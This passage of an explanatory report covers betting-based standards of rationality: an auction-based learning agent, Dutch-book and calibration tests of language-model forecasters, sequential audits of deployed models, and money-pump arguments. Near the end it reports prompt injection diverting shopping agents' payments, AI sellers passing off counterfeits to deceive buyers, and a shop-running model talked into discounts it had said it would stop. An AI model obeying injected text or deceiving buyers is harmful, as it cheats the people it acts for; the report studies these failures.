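Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Together the conditions solve the problem of choosing between 5 and 10. If the payoffs are rescaled to 0.5 and 1, one hypothesis recommends the larger payoff and promises 1. The agent receives the promised 1 in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent must therefore estimate 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the larger payoff nearly always. The rich trader has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis that promises little for an option can't stop another from promising more.

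In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis that recommends A and promises 1/2 also keeps its promise in every test. By the same argument, the agent takes A in a fraction of rounds that tends to 1. The hypothesis that recommends B and promises 1 loses one point in every test.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that dropping the promises and following whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward fails if the agent tests hypotheses in different circumstances. Suppose it can choose between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. If it tests "take the larger number" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller number" only in even rounds, the first rule averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent follows the second even though the first earns more in every round. With promises, the first rule can promise 0.9 in even rounds, and the agent is not allowed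 to keep rejecting it without testing it there.

### An auction for the right to decide

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*.

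Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option with an actual reward of 0.5 and a promised reward of 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends an option with an actual reward of 0.1 and a promised reward of 0.9. Both hypotheses start with a wealth of 1 to keep the example short, although they start with 0 in the original construction.

| Round | Wealth of 1 and 2 | Bids of 1 and 2 | Winner | Reward | Allowances of 1 and 2 |
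|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 and 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.125 |
| 3 | 2.5 and 0.575 | 0.5 and 0.575 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.333 and 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.833 and 0.183 | 0.5 and 0.183 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.063 |

Hypothesis 2 pays 0.9 for a reward of 0.1 in the first round and can then afford only 0.45. Its allowance lets it win again in round 3, but it doesn't win after that until round 13. Its next win is in round 63, and the round number of each later win is about five times the previous one.

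The auction meets the first condition because the winning bids can exceed the rewards by only a small average amount per round. Total wealth equals the starting wealth plus all allowances and rewards, minus all winning bids. If the starting wealth is 0, the winning bids exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance, because no hypothesis can go into debt. The allowances in round *n* add up to about 1.64/*n*, since the sum of 1/*i*² is about 1.64. After a million rounds, the allowances total about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

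It meets the second condition because each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little wealth to bid its full promise, which means its wealth is below 1. If this keeps happening, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in tests. A hypothesis that never won would accumulate money until it could bid whatever it promised.

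The auction requires little computation beyond running the hypotheses, because the agent only has to find the highest bid. If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the agent's running time exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like. In an interview on Filan's AI X-risk Research Podcast, Oesterheld contrasts this with logical induction, where the market has to search for prices at which the traders' orders balance.

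However, a BRIA can't run within the same limit as all the hypotheses it covers if it keeps facing decisions where it has at least two options and its estimate is below 1. If it did, one of the hypotheses could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent won't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis again and again without ever testing it.

### What the agent can count on

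Suppose that in each round a fast program can compute a number *L*ₙ and identify an option whose reward is sure to be at least *L*ₙ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of *L*ₙ. The proof is the argument used above for the offer, with a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *L*ₙ.

The result extends to payoffs that are merely unpredictable. Suppose an option's payoffs, in the rounds when the agent takes it, average μ in every subsequence that a program with the agent's computing time could select in advance. This is von Mises's requirement with a time limit. For any small ε, consider the hypothesis that always recommends this option and promises μ − ε. The rounds in which the agent tests this hypothesis form one of these subsequences, so the hypothesis gains about ε per test. The agent can't keep rejecting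 it, so the agent's average reward is at least μ in the limit. For example, if distant binary digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, with an average of 0.5, the agent learns to choose a payoff equal to such a digit over a sure payment of 0.4 but not over one of 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version in which the payoffs are 0 or 1 and no betting strategy that runs within the time limit can get rich by betting on them. If the agent's average reward kept falling below 1/2 − ε, a Skeptic could get rich by staking a small fraction of his capital on 0 whenever the agent tested the hypothesis that promises 1/2 − ε. The payoffs would then be predictable, which contradicts the assumption.

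### Two agents in a game

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other, each treating the other as part of its environment. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a single action, whatever the other does. Each BRIA gets at least this much on average in the limit. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs plays with frequencies as close to that mixture as we like. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

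In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0, the maximin payoff is 0.2. Two BRIAs can cooperate in nearly every round of this game. Both always estimate 0.5. They cooperate and test nothing in 98% of rounds, and no hypothesis can predict which rounds these are. In each remaining round, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, and the other defects. The tests therefore never yield more than 0.2, so the records of these hypotheses fall without limit.

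Repeated games also have folk theorems, but those assume players who care about future rewards, whereas a BRIA cares only about the current round. Cooperation here depends on when the agents test hypotheses. The hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 1 would keep its promise in any ordinary round, but the agents test it only when the other player defects. The criterion therefore allows biased testing, and the theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, not that they usually will.

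Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because whenever one defects the other does too. A hypothesis can break this pattern if it bases its recommendation on something the copy doesn't see, such as a spot on the wall. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

### Losses that never stop

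Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the theorem on guaranteed payoffs as protection against schemes for extracting money. An agent that can always choose a sure payoff of 0.5 will get at least 0.5 on average in the limit. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the agent's total losses can still grow forever.

In some cases a BRIA must accept losing trades infinitely often. Suppose the agent can keep 0.5 or accept a trade that leaves it with 0.1, and one hypothesis always recommends the trade and promises 1. If the agent kept estimating 1, it would overestimate its reward, so it rejects this hypothesis infinitely often. The hypothesis's record must therefore fall without limit, which requires infinitely many tests, and the agent loses 0.4 in each. The other party to the trade gains an unlimited amount without risking anything, so a BRIA is not unexploitable in the sense that this report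 uses for prices.

The losses can also fall on particular rounds. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises nothing except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., when it recommends the bad trade and promises 1. Between one of these rounds and the next, its allowances add up to at least 0.69, so it can always outbid an honest hypothesis that promises 0.5. The agent makes the bad trade in every one of these rounds, yet its average loss tends to 0. Smaller allowances only move the problem to rarer rounds, because they must still add up to infinity. These losses are harmless if all rounds matter equally, but not if the rare rounds are the important ones.

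A logical inductor can evaluate a new trader with less risk than an agent can test a hypothesis, because a trader with very little money hardly affects the prices, while an agent must either follow a recommendation or not. Oesterheld acknowledges in the interview that the agent will still occasionally follow a hypothesis that gives disastrous advice. The theory limits each round's loss to 1, so it does not cover an action that ruins every later round.

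### Must a rational agent toss coins?

An agent can avoid regret in the Simplified Adversarial Offer by randomizing, if B's payoff depends on a separate run of the agent's program with different random draws. If the agent takes each option half the time, both pay 1/2 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize this way. An adversary would need to know the machine's exact state and inputs, as well as the program, to predict the draws. They still object to requiring randomization, partly because they think a theory of rational choice should assume as little as possible about the environment.

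Their other objection is that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. They use a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The environment computes the probability *p* that the agent takes option C, and makes C pay 1/4 + *p*/2. Option D always pays *p*/4 more.

| Probability of taking C | C pays | D pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
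| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent earns the most by always taking C, but it then regrets not taking D. A learner that drives its regret to zero ends up with the lowest reward. A deterministic BRIA gets 0.75 whenever it takes C and 0.25 whenever it takes D, so it learns to take C.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and those who hold the prediction fixed when comparing actions will prefer D. BRIAs' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the results expected if the agent takes it. This dispute doesn't matter in a version of the example where C and D have the same payoff at each *p*. Regret is then always zero, even though the agent earns 0.75 by always taking C and only 0.25 by always taking D. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee a good result when the environment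 responds to the agent's probabilities.

A BRIA that never randomizes can do badly. Suppose a predictor puts a reward of 1 in whichever of two boxes the agent will not take. A deterministic agent always gets nothing, yet it can still meet both BRIA conditions, because every prediction that a box holds the reward proves false when the agent tests it by taking that box. The agent would get 1/2 on average by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. If "toss a coin" is one of the listed options, the theorem on random payoffs applies and a BRIA learns to choose it. The case against requiring randomization is convincing, but an agent that can randomize should have it among its options.

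Other researchers still use regret. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis gives a set of distributions for the result of each action, and the agent prepares for the worst one. The post *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* explains that the algorithm forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then balances acting on what it has learned against trying other actions.

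### Plans longer than one step

A BRIA considers only the current round. If taking a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards in the next thousand rounds, the agent still takes it. When a task has a fixed length, the agent can treat a plan for the whole task as a single option. For tasks without an end, Oesterheld suggests in the interview that hypotheses could promise the total of all future rewards, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes a day later, 0.81 if two days later, and so on. The winner of each auction would receive this total gradually.

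Other hypotheses may win the later auctions. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan must therefore bid less than the plan is worth, in case a foolish bidder takes over at step 50. Oesterheld and colleagues mention auctions in which hypotheses bid on several decisions together, but these need a rule for whether a higher bidder may buy out a plan halfway. Suppose a plan will pay 0.8 or 0.2, depending on a coin toss along the way, and its owner bought it for 0.5. An outsider who can force a sale for just over 0.5 will do so only after a lucky toss. The owner then averages about 0.35 from a plan worth 0.5.

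In an older approach, which John Holland developed in the 1980s and Eric Baum in the 1990s, each winner pays the previous one. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement a "deep market", in which each agent sells the state of the task to the next. An agent early in the chain makes money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay for.

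Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Economy of Minds*. Each agent is the same model with its own instructions, fixed bid and wealth. The highest eligible bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward. On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but averaged 43.9% across runs. A single unrestricted agent scored 51.9%.

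On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5% and a single agent 45%. Without the auction, the full system's average fell to 48.0%. Without the step that replaces failed agents with amended versions, it fell to 26.0%. Replacing failed agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the auction.

Qi and colleagues give each new agent a bid just above those of its current competitors, so that it wins at least once. But they delete agents whose wealth falls below zero, so a few unlucky early tests can permanently remove a good agent. In a BRIA, by contrast, allowances let every hypothesis be tested again.

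## Betting against language models

Researchers have tried betting tests on language models. A model may give probabilities that contradict each other on a single occasion, or be poorly calibrated over many forecasts. If it trades on someone's behalf, other traders may be able to take money from it repeatedly. Evidence of one failure is not evidence of the others, and most studies measure only one.

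### Dutch books in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar looked for Dutch books in the stock-market forecasts of 15 models. They drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date, and collected 365,100 answers. For each stock-day, a model received the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and was asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The ranges came from four bins with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, which can be combined in 14 ways, excluding the empty range and the one that covers everything. Each question went to a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

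A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, then found the stakes with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. One of the more incoherent sets of answers included these three:

| Range of the return | Stated probability | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy 1/3 of a ticket |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell 1/3 of a ticket |

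The two parts cost 0.7833 together, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one of the parts and pays out 1/3 on the whole. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, he keeps a third of the price difference, about 0.011.

The most coherent model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean of 0.199. The guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, so making Mistral's answers coherent would mean changing at least one of the 14 by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Even a profit of 0.0021 is too large to come from rounding, since rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

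The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the outcomes. Memorizing an outcome would make a model look both accurate and coherent, so memorization could account for part of the correlation.

Further experiments showed that GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depends on the questions it is asked. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about combinations of two stocks' returns, the bettor's profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Extra questions can only help the bettor, so they also compared sets of eight questions each. Some sets were linked, meaning that four joint probabilities had to sum to a single-stock probability. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets than for the others, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison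 using two days instead of two stocks.

Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit roughly tenfold. A note from the user that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the most harmful. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% and one about having had coffee also each made the answers significantly less coherent. Chance variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

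Nobody could have collected these profits, because the forecasts were not offers to trade. A model that quoted prices might quote them all together, and GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query. Ordinary users ask one question at a time, so the separate sessions are a fair test of the answers those users get. But the sessions measure incoherence on one occasion, and do not show whether a bettor could win again the next day.

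### Earlier checks and an attempted repair

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) had already used a bettor's guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. The bettor trades with an automated market maker that starts from the model's probabilities. If he moves a price from *p*₀ to *p*, his profit is ln *p* − ln *p*₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *p*₀) if it does not.

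Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The bettor does best to move the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns him 0.01 whether or not the event happens. The model's answers imply chances of 0.5 and 0.4 for the same event, so the calculation behind Jeffreys's law applies with the model as both forecasters, and the profit is −2 ln *Z*.

This measure penalizes contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. The sum of the answers 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs.

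Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on ten logical rules. OpenAI's o1-mini was then one of the best reasoning models, but on 58% of the event-and-negation pairs built from prediction-market questions, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Over all ten rules, the correlation between the bettor's profit and the Brier score was 0.62 for the prediction-market questions and 0.49 for questions generated from news articles. It was higher, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. For the rule about an event and its negation, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. Part of the overall correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

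If incoherence caused the inaccuracy, removing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, works out how the bettor would move the prices, and reports the adjusted prices as its forecasts. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

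The repair can leave contradictions even under the rule it is meant to enforce. If three wordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each of the first two with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. A forecaster who knows nothing can also satisfy the negation rule perfectly by answering 50% to every question. A coherence score may therefore be a useful sign of accuracy in models that weren't trained for coherence, but a poor target for training.

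Preferences can be inconsistent too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that usually picks A over B and B over C pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every combination of model and dataset violated this condition by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. The study did not involve betting against the models, and the violations do not mean that a money pump exists. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time violates the condition, but its majority choices still rank A above B above C.

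### Calibration is not profit

Measuring calibration requires a record of outcomes. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with market prices, and measures the models' calibration error and the return they would have earned by betting. Here the market is Forecaster and the model is Skeptic. One group of models had a lower calibration error and better Brier scores than another, but did worse at betting.

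A less accurate forecast can earn more money than a more accurate one. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.60, and a ticket that pays 1 if it happens is priced at 0.55. A bettor who uses a model's forecast of 0.54 sells tickets and loses 0.05 on each, on average, while a bettor who uses a forecast of 0.80 buys them and gains 0.05, even though 0.80 is much further from the true chance. Profit on a ticket depends on which side of the price the bettor takes, while calibration and the Brier score ignore the price.

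Skeptic can also test a model's calibration as the outcomes come in. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops a test for forecasts of quantiles, such as the delivery time that only one parcel in ten should exceed. Skeptic bets at the odds implied by the forecast and can vary his stake with features such as distance. If parcels exceed the forecast time too often on long routes and too rarely on short ones, the overall frequency may look right, but a Skeptic who takes distance into account will make money.

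### Audits with a running capital

The same kind of test martingale can check claims about a deployed model that don't involve probability forecasts. In an early example, *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), an auditor bets that a model's behavior has changed since an earlier version passed its safety checks. The auditor needs only the model's outputs and can detect a change with hundreds of prompts.

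Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, test whether a company bills its users honestly. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, so a dishonest provider could report three tokens for "Morocco" when the model used one. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write the text it returned. If *E*ᵢ is the reported number minus this estimate for output *i*, his capital becomes

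*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁(1 + λ*E*ᵢ),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With an honest provider, *E*ᵢ averages zero, so the bet is fair. If every output has five tokens too many and λ is 0.01, the capital grows by 5% each time and passes 20 after 62 outputs.

In experiments on models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the audit detected simulated overcharging within about 70 outputs, with false alarms limited to 5%. The auditor must know the probability the model gives each possible next token. That is feasible for open models, but for others it requires the provider's cooperation or a legal right of access.

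Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, audited a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked the same 81 notes in each of 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 answers. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The audit tested the hypothesis that the agreement rate is at least 83% in every group that makes up 5% or more of the cases.

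The auditor chooses which group to sample next and bets that the system will be right less than 83% of the time there. If he bets on 60%, a correct answer multiplies his capital by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35. In a group where the system is right 60% of the time, he can expect his capital to reach 20 after about 20 cases. If he samples from all the answers, 88% of which are correct, he steadily loses capital. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an auditor that learns from earlier results where errors are likely. It concentrated on the weak categories and exposed the system's weakness with fewer cases than audits with a fixed sampling plan.

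Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that audits with fixed plans often passed systems with a serious weakness. They therefore treat a pass as a statement about one auditor's strategy. It extends to the whole system only if that strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists. They also prove that an auditor who sets a number of cases in which to find a weakness cannot meaningfully declare a pass before using them all.

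*E-valuator* (2025) runs a sequential test while an AI agent is working. A separate program scores each step, and the test raises an alarm when the scores look more like those of failed attempts than successful ones. The test limits how often an alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. In all these audits, the capital measures evidence rather than real money.

### Agents that lose money

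In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped on behalf of customers in a simulated market of restaurants and contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the agent. Prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the agent was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, but it had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

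Honest businesses could profit from a different weakness. All the models chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business gained more from replying quickly than from offering a better price. But the agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment measures how easily someone can mislead an agent once, not whether the agent would keep paying after being cheated.

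In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The market that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Those with the weaker model could still gain from a trade, despite the worse prices, if they valued the item at more than they paid. Nobody designed the market to be adversarial or tried to drain an agent's budget.

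In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers over many rounds. Sellers had a reason to cheat because they earned $4 from an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 from a counterfeit, a low-quality product advertised as high-quality. Each counterfeit cost the deceived buyer $4. Although buyers could see the sellers' past ratings, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales were counterfeit. In another version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which a deceived buyer could collect for a $1 fee. Counterfeits then fell to an average of 14.0 out of 461.6 sales.

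This is repeated deception at the buyers' expense, but even without deposits the buyers gained more from honest trades than they lost to cheats. Their budgets were reset each round, so no series of losses could bankrupt them. *BazaarBench* (2026) is better suited to following losses over time because its 100 agents trade for 30 simulated days from inventories that carry over.

The closest case to repeated extraction is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into discount codes, lower prices after the fact and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One of them pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The customers risked nothing and could repeat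 the trick, both of which a bettor needs to exploit someone without limit.

The shop's losses reflect Claude's own mistakes as well as exploitation by customers. Anthropic reports that the shop's value fell most steeply when Claude bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without checking costs. Claude also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in a second phase, although customers could still manipulate it.

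## Unexploitability compared with expected-utility coherence

In the previous section, some language models gave contradictory forecasts that nobody could profit from, while Claude's shop lost money simply by selling below cost. Yet according to an influential argument about AI, inconsistency makes an agent exploitable, so an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it maximizes expected utility. The strength of this argument depends on what "exploit" means, and the standards discussed so far define it differently.

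| Standard | Opponents | What "not exploited" means | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's coherence | Every finite set of bets at the stated prices | No sure loss of any size, on one occasion | NP-complete to check for yes-or-no statements |
| Bounded capital for Skeptic | One continuous strategy, or a mixture of several | Skeptic's total capital never exceeds its starting value, however long the game | For yes-or-no events, little more than running Skeptic's strategy |
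| Calibration | Strategies that react only to the forecast | The average error per day tends to 0, though the total may grow | A small table and a random draw each day |
| Logical induction | Traders that run in polynomial time | No unlimited total gain at limited risk, over an infinite run | A program exists but is far too slow to use |
| No swap regret | An opponent in a repeated game who knows the learner's method | His average payoff can't stay above his Stackelberg value | Polynomial in the number of actions |
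| BRIA | Hypotheses that run within a time limit | In the limit, the average reward is at least what the agent could surely have had, though total losses may grow | Slightly more than the hypotheses' own limit |

Coherence depends on the prices alone, so a bettor can check it before seeing any outcome. Every other standard in the table depends on a record of outcomes, proofs or payoffs.

### Coherent but exploitable, and the reverse

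A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.99 on every toss of a fair coin, whatever came before, is coherent because her prices come from a probability distribution. But suppose Skeptic spends half his capital on heads tickets and half on tails tickets before each toss. Heads multiplies his capital by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.01, or 50, so one of each multiplies it by about 25. After ten tosses with five tails, he has about 10 million times his starting capital.

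A logical inductor has the opposite fault. No efficient trader exploits it, but its prices are incoherent every day, because no program can produce coherent prices for all the sentences of arithmetic. If one could, another program could go through the sentences one by one and accept either the sentence or its negation, whichever had the higher price in conjunction with everything accepted so far. Because the prices were coherent, the price of the whole conjunction would never fall to 0, so the accepted sentences would never contradict each other or the axioms. The program would then generate a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

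In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, prices are incoherent every day. All but finitely many sentences have a price of 0, so for some sentences φ, both φ and "not φ" are free. Anyone who took one share of each would be sure to receive 1. A fast trader may occasionally make this trade, but it can't keep doing so.

This example depends on the limit on the traders. A bettor with unlimited time who could trade every sentence would find a new bargain each day and get rich without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as weaker than de Finetti's because it excludes only the Dutch books that an efficient algorithm can construct. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the BRIA criterion could also imply this kind of coherence.

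### Forecasts that change

Coherence applies to the prices someone quotes at one time. Many philosophers also want a rule for changing them. Suppose that on Monday morning a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to rain on both Monday and Tuesday, 0.1 to rain on Monday only, 0.1 to rain on Tuesday only, and 0.4 to two dry days. Her probability of rain on Monday is therefore 0.5. If Monday is wet, the rule known as conditioning requires her to raise her probability of rain on Tuesday to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

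The philosopher David Lewis defended conditioning with a Dutch book made of bets placed at different times. Suppose each ticket pays 1 if it wins, and a bettor knows that the forecaster will lower her probability of a wet Tuesday to 0.3 if Monday is wet. On Monday morning, he sells her a ticket on both days being wet for 0.4 and spends the money on 0.8 of a ticket on a wet Monday, which is priced at 0.5. If Monday is dry, he breaks even. If it is wet, he collects 0.8 and buys back the ticket he sold for 0.3, which leaves him 0.5 ahead.

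However, Vovk (2024) points out in *The diachronic Bayesian* that the bettor learns the forecaster's later forecasts only when she announces them. Vovk proves that, as long as no forecast gives a possible outcome probability 0, any series of outcomes and forecasts for the remaining days could have come from a forecaster who conditions perfectly on everything she learns, including things the bettor never sees. Avoiding Dutch books over time therefore does not restrict how her forecasts change.

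In the example, the forecaster may have seen new satellite pictures by Tuesday morning. Perhaps after a wet Monday such pictures raise her forecast to 0.9 five times in six and lower it to 0.3 once in six, for an average of 0.8. The bettor then loses 0.1 five times in six and gains 0.5 once in six, so his expected gain is zero.

Vovk instead proposes testing changes in forecasts by betting with limited capital. Each day Skeptic buys tickets on the whole future and sells them back the next day at the new prices. Suppose her forecast after a wet Monday falls to 0.3 half the time and rises to 0.9 the other half. If Skeptic makes the bet above once for each unit of his capital, his capital grows by half or shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 20 wet Mondays he has about 20 times what he started with. He could have lost money, so this isn't a Dutch book, but his gain is good evidence that she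 overreacts to bad pictures.

Vovk mentions limited computing power as another reason to depart from conditioning. Someone still working through old information may sensibly change her forecast without observing anything new. A logical inductor does this whenever its prices improve.

### The argument from money pumps

The argument about AI concerns preferences as well as probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between gambles maximize expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when they meet four conditions:

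- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when it is large enough.

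Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AI systems would come to meet such conditions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, which leaves it with what it started with and less money. If every violation of the four conditions exposes an agent to losses of this kind, and if developers and competition remove such weaknesses, capable systems should end up acting as expected-utility maximizers.

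*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines whether money pumps can establish the conditions of expected-utility theory as requirements of rationality. Gustafsson requires a money pump to show that an otherwise rational agent would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The situation only has to be possible to support a claim about rationality, but a prediction about AI systems needs situations that those systems will actually meet.

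The link between exploitation and expected utility also doesn't follow from mathematics alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and de Finetti's theorem restricts probabilities, not preferences. The missing claim is that every strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility could be strictly improved. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes this claim precise and proves it false in general. Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however tiny, but it gets a lower risk in return. Completeness is the most disputed condition.

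### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two job offers will take whichever one pays a dollar more. A person who can't compare a job near her parents with a more interesting one abroad will probably still be undecided if one of them pays a dollar more.

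An agent with such a gap can avoid being money-pumped by never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it owns A and has gaps between A and B and between B and A−, which is A minus a dollar. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, but its preferences don't force it to make both trades. If it follows the rule, it refuses A− after trading away A and keeps B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, this rule never makes it act against a preference.

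In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) reply that gaps in an agent's preferences are wasteful even if nobody can money-pump the agent. Wentworth had earlier described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member can veto a trade. He had argued that this committee needn't follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He changed his mind because the members could do better by signing a contract. In the new example, John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows.

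| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to accept both trades, John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

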